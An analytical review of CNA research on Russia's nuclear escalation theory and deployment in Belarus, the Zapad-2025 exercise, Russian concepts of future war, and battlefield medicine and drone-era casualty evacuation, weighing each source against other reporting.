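Escalation management is the use of threats, signals and limited force to keep a conflict from growing in ways a state does not want. In Russian theory, leaders first judge what kind of conflict it is, then choose measures to suit it, and finally decide whether the conditions for nuclear use exist. Fink and colleagues reproduce a simplified scheme from a 2020 CNA study by Michael Kofman, Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds, who based it on Russian military writing. The scheme illustrates options planners might offer and is not a known war plan.

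| Level of conflict | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| Peacetime | Monitoring; political, economic and information measures |
| Military threat | Higher readiness, weapons tests, deployments; threats against vital targets; possibly single precision strikes |
| Local war | Conventional operations; groups of precision strikes; threats to use nuclear weapons |
| Regional war | Mass precision strikes; demonstrative or limited use of nuclear weapons |
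| Large-scale war | Mass use of non-strategic nuclear weapons against enemy forces; limited nuclear strikes on military and economic targets |
| Nuclear war | Mass use of strategic and non-strategic nuclear weapons |

Some Russian officials and experts describe the conflict both as a limited operation in Ukraine and as a war with the West. The distinction matters because, under this scheme, the first description would allow nuclear threats and the second might allow nuclear use.

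In nuclear sharing, a nuclear state bases weapons on an ally's territory and involves the ally in their possible use. Russia had long argued that NATO's version broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it now cites NATO as its model. In February 2022, Belarus amended its constitution to drop its non-nuclear status. Putin promised it Iskander-M missiles that June, and on 25 March 2023 he announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons there. Belarus operates the Iskander-M missiles and Su-25 aircraft, both of which can carry conventional or nuclear weapons, while Russia keeps control of the warheads.

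Rosa-Hernández and her co-authors studied Russia's nuclear deployment in Belarus in *When Nuclear Weapons Return to Belarus*, which CNA published in October 2025. They collected public reports of the deployment and reviewed Russia's nuclear doctrine, then examined satellite images of the Belarusian military sites involved.

Satellite images can show that an army is building something and sometimes suggest its purpose. *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which tracks nuclear forces, describes one example. According to a leaked CIA document, a Russian officer inspected a site near the town of Asipovichy in February 2023 as a possible place to store warheads. A later satellite image showed an upgraded enclosure inside a military depot there. Neither the document nor the image showed warheads, and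 FAS wrote only that the enclosure "could be intended" for them.

The CNA team used Russian defence journals to interpret the activity. Pre-war Russian theory had prescribed displays of military capability, higher combat readiness, weapons tests, combined exercises and deployments to threatened borders for the period before armed conflict. The team found that Russia and Belarus had taken some form of every measure, and concluded that Russia was largely following its existing theory.

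The team defined change as anything the older theory and practice did not account for. Russia had moved to base nuclear weapons in an allied country, and its doctrine now treated an attack on Belarus like an attack on Russia. It was also relying more on non-strategic nuclear weapons, after years of shifting towards conventional weapons. Recent articles proposed pre-emption and added "proxy war" to the list of conflict types. The team therefore expects Russia to stage nuclear demonstrations at lower levels of conflict than before.

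This comparison is good evidence that the deployment fits Russian theory, but weaker evidence of why Putin ordered it. The team cites an article that recommends placing dual-capable systems outside Russia. Sukhorutchenko and his colleagues made a similar recommendation, for air- and sea-based systems, in May 2023. If that is the article the team cites, it appeared two months after Putin's announcement and cannot have prompted it.

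Lieutenant General Igor Kolesnikov connects theory and practice more closely. He heads the directorate that guards Russia's nuclear warheads and was in charge of carrying out the Belarus arrangement. In 2024 he and a retired general argued that Russia and Belarus needed nuclear countermeasures against growing threats. His job gives his views unusual weight, but he too was writing after the decision.

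It is also uncertain whether any warheads are in Belarus. CNA's summary first describes the deployment as reported and later treats it as a fact. A month after the CNA report, the monitoring group iSANS wrote in *The Belarusian nuclear myth 2* (2025) that it had found no evidence of nuclear weapons in the country. According to Pozirk's *UN researcher doubts presence of Russian nukes in Belarus*, Pavel Podvig of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research thought Belarus most likely had none, because Russia's system for handling warheads rules out sending them there.

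This doubt affects the CNA team's warning that NATO would have very little time to react to a launch from Belarus. For a nuclear launch, that is true only if the warheads are already near the missiles, since moving them from Russia would take time and might be noticed. The doubt matters less for the findings on exercises, new storage sites and trained Belarusian crews, which can worry NATO even if the warheads stay in Russia.

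### Lukashenko's reasons

About three weeks after the CNA report, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published Rosa-Hernández and Eveleth's article on Zapad-2025, a large Russian-Belarusian military exercise held that September. Belarus's defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, had announced in August that the exercise would include planning for the use of nuclear weapons and the Oreshnik, a new mobile missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The exercise was smaller than earlier ones and largely conventional, at least in public.

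Rosa-Hernández and Eveleth compared official footage of Zapad-2025 with footage of nuclear exercises in 2024. In 2024, state media blurred the warheads on Iskander missiles, implying that they were real. In the Zapad-2025 footage from Kaliningrad, the warheads were visible and carried a white stripe, which suggested that they were ordinary training versions. Belarusian Su-25s, which had practised nuclear bombing in 2024, supported ground troops during Zapad-2025. The two governments may have kept the nuclear part of the exercise secret, but Rosa-Hernández and Eveleth argue that secrecy would not explain why Belarusian officials also toned down their public statements.

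They attribute the restraint to President Alexander Lukashenko's concern for his political survival. Russian nuclear weapons offer him protection and let him pose as the leader of an independent, responsible state, but they also tie him more closely to Moscow, so he was trying to keep some freedom of action. Belarus invited foreign observers to the exercise, including some from NATO countries, and promoted it as an example of military transparency. It also freed 52 political prisoners in return for the US lifting sanctions on its national airline, and warned Poland and Lithuania about stray Russian drones.

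The authors acknowledge that Russia may instead have cut the exercise because it needed the troops in Ukraine, and that Moscow may have tolerated Lukashenko's diplomacy because it was useful. On 25 September, soon after Zapad ended, Lukashenko told reporters that the Oreshnik was still on its way.

Their account of Lukashenko's motives has some outside support. According to iSANS's *The Belarusian Nuclear Myth*, he tries to raise his standing by claiming that the return of nuclear weapons was his idea and that he and Putin would decide on their use as equals, although Russia controls the warheads.

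The CNA report explains what Russia gains from the arrangement, the Bulletin article explains what Lukashenko gains, and the two accounts are mostly compatible. A deployment that discourages Western interference in Belarus serves both Russia and Lukashenko. *Nuclear Belarus*, an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, also identifies deterring such interference as a main Russian aim. It adds that Moscow wanted to intimidate NATO, share responsibility with Belarus and strengthen its position in future arms control talks. It finds less evidence that Russia was trying to reassure Belarus. This need not contradict the Bulletin article, since Lukashenko may value a guarantee that Moscow gave for other reasons.

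The two accounts differ more on how large a nuclear role the forces in Belarus have. The CNA team emphasises Russia's renewed reliance on non-strategic nuclear weapons, while Rosa-Hernández and Eveleth infer from Zapad that the dual-capable systems in Belarus were still mainly conventional. Both can be true, because a missile can have a conventional role on most days and a nuclear role in a crisis. But an exercise without nuclear displays is weak evidence about what Russia would do in a war.

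### Developments since the report

The CNA team had said that closer ties could bring further deployments to Belarus, such as the Oreshnik. In December 2025, Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies used commercial satellite images to identify a probable Oreshnik base at a former airfield in Belarus, according to The Star's *Russia likely placing new hypersonic missiles at former airbase in Belarus* (2025). The images showed features typical of a Russian strategic missile base.

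Zapad-2025 was restrained, but in May 2026 Russia and Belarus held a nuclear exercise that Putin called their armies' first joint training in managing strategic and tactical nuclear forces. Putin and Lukashenko took part on 21 May. The units resembled those that Soviet planners would have used for a nuclear war in Europe, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Held Major Nuclear Drill*. Lukashenko may still want some independence from Moscow, but by then he was willing to display the nuclear partnership.

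The exercise did not settle whether Russia keeps warheads in Belarus. RBC-Ukraine's *New threat to Ukraine from Belarus* (2026) reports that the Russian Defence Ministry announced that its troops had delivered nuclear munitions there, and that Belarusian units practised receiving them and loading them onto launchers. FPRI's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes the deliveries as mock.

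## Research on drones, uncrewed vehicles and battlefield medicine

Rosa-Hernández has also used Russian military journals to study the conventional war in Ukraine. Of all her work, this deals most directly with new military technology. One report, on what Russian officers expect of future wars, touches on drones and artificial intelligence. Two studies of military medicine cover the uncrewed vehicles that Russian forces have tried using to evacuate their wounded.

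### Russian ideas about future war

On 5 August 2025, CNA published *Russian Concepts of Future Warfare Based on Lessons from the Ukraine War*, which she wrote with Michael Petersen and Paul Schwartz of the Russia Studies Program. They drew mainly on *Military Thought* and other leading military journals, but also used think-tank publications, newspaper coverage and official doctrine. They examined three areas in which Russian forces had suffered major setbacks: ground offensives, control of the Black Sea and control of the air.

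They mainly argue that drones have changed tactics, but Russian thinking about strategy and large operations has barely changed. She wrote on Bluesky, under the name Rosa, that Russia still approached a possible war with NATO with "the same operational assumptions it had before 2022". Russian planners still want to prepare the ground in a "Threatening Period" before the fighting, then use overwhelming force in the "Initial Period" and long-range strikes to wear down the enemy's will. They hope to avoid a grinding war like the one in Ukraine.

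These ideas survived in Russian writing on ground warfare. Russian writers admit that their tanks and motorised infantry could not break through and advance quickly. They blame a "transparent battlefield", where drones and other sensors detect any concentration of troops almost at once and massed or precision fire then hits it. Most of them still conclude that the army needs more troops and better ways to suppress the enemy's sensors and weapons so that it can manoeuvre again.

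Naval writers reason similarly. Ukraine has no traditional navy, yet it destroyed Russian warships with uncrewed boats and missiles. Naval writers mostly propose ways to make ships harder to find and sink, without changing the fleet's purpose. Air power theorists want a larger force, stronger air defences and better long-range strike. They offer few new ideas for destroying enemy air defences, even though Russia never gained control of the air over Ukraine.

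The CNA team describes the general attitude among Russian military thinkers as a mixture of "confirmation bias and technological fetishism". These thinkers believe their concepts were right and blame problems on poor planning and unexpected Western support for Ukraine. They expect artificial intelligence, the next generation of uncrewed systems and better tactics to solve the remaining problems. In the executive summary, the team mentions artificial intelligence only as one of these remedies, and does not describe any particular AI system or discuss weapons that choose their own targets.

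*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines that technology directly and finds that Russia is moving step by step towards autonomous decision-making, particularly among units in combat. This is compatible with the CNA finding, because an army can adopt new drones quickly while its theorists keep planning for the same kind of war. But the debate in military journals may make Russian thinking look more static than it is, because an officer who writes for the General Staff's own journal has little to gain by arguing that the General Staff's doctrine has failed.

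The CNA team warns against mistaking this conservatism for weakness. They think a Russian force much like the one of 2025 could, in five years, achieve its aims in a more limited war, for instance in the Baltic region. That judgment depends heavily on the war being limited, since the same concepts failed in Ukraine. They advise possible opponents to improve early warning and to make military, economic and civilian sites more resilient against long-range strikes.

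### A medical service unprepared for the war

Nine months before that report, Rosa-Hernandez (2024), in *We Need a Medic!*, examined how Russia cared for its wounded. With contributions from Patrick Enochs, she surveyed Russian defence periodicals from 2021 to 2024. For each article, she asked what it revealed about medical care, which problems and solutions the medical staff saw, and what lessons they drew.

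She argues that Russia invaded Ukraine with a medical service organised for peacetime. The Kremlin expected a quick victory, and commanders left medical staff out of their planning. Few of the doctors and nurses setting up field units near the border in early 2022 believed a war was coming, and the service's official priorities still leaned towards COVID-19. Surgeons were soon operating around the clock, staff gave their own blood to make up for shortages, and Russia had to send some of the wounded to Belarus.

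The Defence Ministry then adapted by calling up reservists and civilian doctors, building hospitals, expanding first-aid training and setting up remote consultations with specialists in Moscow and St Petersburg. It also moved surgeons closer to the front, where they could stabilise patients and decide who most needed evacuation. To avoid Ukrainian fire, medical units removed the medical emblem from their vehicles and moved from tents into concrete buildings where they could. Rosa-Hernández concludes that care remained poor but was improving, and that a long war could still overwhelm the system.

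Evacuation was one of the worst problems. Russian military writers accept the "golden hour", the time after an injury when treatment is most likely to prevent death. But according to the Russian news site Verstka, seriously wounded soldiers waited an average of 3.5 hours for evacuation from the combat zone between autumn 2022 and spring 2023. Soviet forces in Afghanistan had evacuated the wounded by helicopter, but Russia did not control the air over Ukraine, so most of the wounded had to leave the front by road. One soldier with shrapnel in both legs waited until a comrade tried to drive him out. Ukrainian forces hit the car, and he lost both legs.

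Rosa-Hernández acknowledges the limits of her sources. She calls the reliability of the defence journals "questionable", and their articles tend to portray the Russian forces too favourably. Her medical sample was small because most articles in the medical journals in 2023 and 2024 were still about the pandemic. Complaints in such journals are more credible than boasts, because the people making them had reason to keep quiet. Even so, her clearest measure of delay came from journalists at Verstka.

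### Evacuation under drones

In 2024, Rosa-Hernández wrote that technology would probably play "a crucial role" in future evacuations and fill gaps when medical units had too many casualties. Her main example was the uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV). Citing her CNA colleague Samuel Bendett, she reported that Russian volunteers were helping to develop, test and assemble UGVs, most of them big enough for one soldier. She and Bendett discussed Russian military medicine and uncrewed vehicles in a public online conversation that November.

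Her next medical study was less optimistic about UGVs. She and Kara Mandell, also of CNA, prepared it as a poster for the March 2026 meeting of AMSUS, a society for US military and other federal health professionals. CNA (2026) released it on 4 March. The abstract, AMSUS's *How Russia's War on Ukraine Changed Russian Military Medicine* (2026), describes a search of defence periodicals from 2022 to 2025, along with legislation, interviews with medical staff and a set of Telegram posts. In her first study, Rosa-Hernández had recommended using social media.

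Rosa Hernandez and Mandell report in *How Russia's War on Ukraine Changed Russian Military Medicine* that, as drones came to dominate the fighting, the average time from wounding to arrival at the first qualified surgical team reached 14.5 hours. The earlier average of 3.5 hours covered only evacuation from the combat zone, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 14.5-hour average also excludes soldiers who died before reaching a surgeon.

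Russian troops tried using UGVs they had assembled themselves to evacuate casualties from the front line. "Kill zones", the areas that drones watch and attack, made the vehicles less effective for evacuation and for every other mission. A UGV spares the driver or stretcher-bearers, but the wounded soldier aboard remains exposed. The two authors therefore conclude that uncrewed evacuation needs protection by other forces, which qualifies the hope of 2024.

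The delays also affected treatment. Soldiers left tourniquets on for so long that many patients suffered irreversible damage from lack of blood, which exposed gaps in training. Forward surgical units had concentrated on damage control, the minimum needed to keep a patient alive for the journey to a larger hospital. They began to perform definitive surgery, the full repair, themselves. This blurred the line between these units and the better-equipped hospitals behind them.

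The patients who reached forward surgeons had less severe injuries than before, although each still needed two operations on average. Rosa-Hernández and Mandell attribute the lower severity to the long wait for surgery, during which many of the most badly wounded died.

### How many of the wounded die

Rosa Hernandez and Mandell report ratios of killed to wounded as high as 1 to 1.3. At that ratio, about 43 per cent of soldiers who are hit die, compared with 25 per cent at the traditional ratio of 1 to 3. Rosa Hernandez and Mandell acknowledge that their sources contain little about soldiers who died before reaching hospital, and the ratio depends on how many did. The sources were also written by Russians for Russian readers, though their purpose was to improve casualty care.

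The figure may come from Ukraine. According to Euromaidan Press, the Ukrainian project "I Want to Live", which encourages Russian soldiers to surrender, gave the same ratio for Russian losses in 2025. The CNA poster does not identify the source of its figure, so the two may not be independent estimates.

Other estimates differ widely. ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026) describes a Ukrainian study of how the ratio changed after spring 2024. Gwara Media's *Russian losses in war with Ukraine amount to 35,000 troops per month* (2026) reports a range from *The Economist* and a claim by President Volodymyr Zelensky. NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026) gives an estimate of Russian deaths and total casualties for the whole war.

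| Estimate | Period | Killed to wounded | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa Hernandez and Mandell, highest ratio reported | Drone phase of the war | 1 to 1.3 | 43% |
| Ukrainian study in ArmyInform | Late 2025 | About 12 to 10 | 56% |
| *The Economist*, in Gwara Media | 2025 | Between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3 | 25–33% |
| Zelensky, in Gwara Media | March 2026 | Nearly 2 to 1 | Nearly 67% |
| CSIS, in NV | February 2022 to June 2026 | Not given; up to 450,000 dead among about 1.4 million killed, wounded or missing | Up to 32% |

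The estimates for 2025 are too far apart to confirm the 43 per cent figure, but they support the view that Russian soldiers who are hit are now more likely to die. The lower CSIS share fits with a recent rise because it includes the early years of the war, when more of the wounded survived. Ukrainian officials have an interest in making Russian losses look heavy, so their figures need particular caution.

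Evidence from the Ukrainian side supports the explanation better than it supports the number. A Ukrainian soldier told the Kyiv Independent that "everything flies directly at the evacuation groups" and that Russian drones found new casualty collection points within hours. Medics often could not reach the front, so soldiers had to treat themselves and one another. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes evacuation as extremely difficult because of drones and artillery.

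Drones may not explain the whole rise. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian commanders often refuse to recover the wounded when drones are overhead, and the study in ArmyInform also cites changes in Russian tactics. Some of the deaths that Rosa-Hernández and Mandell attribute to delay may therefore reflect commanders' decisions as well as the limits drones placed on evacuation.

### Uncrewed does not mean autonomous

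A UGV that carries the wounded is not an autonomous weapons system, even if it drives itself to a field hospital, because it neither selects nor attacks targets. Rosa-Hernández does not describe how the Russian vehicles were steered.

In 2024, Rosa-Hernández mentioned the Zubilo, a Russian uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) for combat and logistics then undergoing trials, citing a Telegram post from July 2023. By August 2025, according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian-American defence initiative, UGV development was accelerating on both sides of the front, and the new designs included drone launchers and mobile air defences. An armed UGV is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses each target by remote control, but it would become one if its software took over that choice, for instance after jamming had cut the operator's link.

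In her medical recommendations, Rosa-Hernández advises American military planners to involve doctors in planning operations, train soldiers in first aid and expect enemies to hit medical units, deliberately or by accident. She takes no position on regulating autonomous weapons in either medical study, and the executive summary of the future warfare report contains no position on it. At the Arms Control Association, Michael Klare, rather than Rosa-Hernández, covered the debate over such rules.
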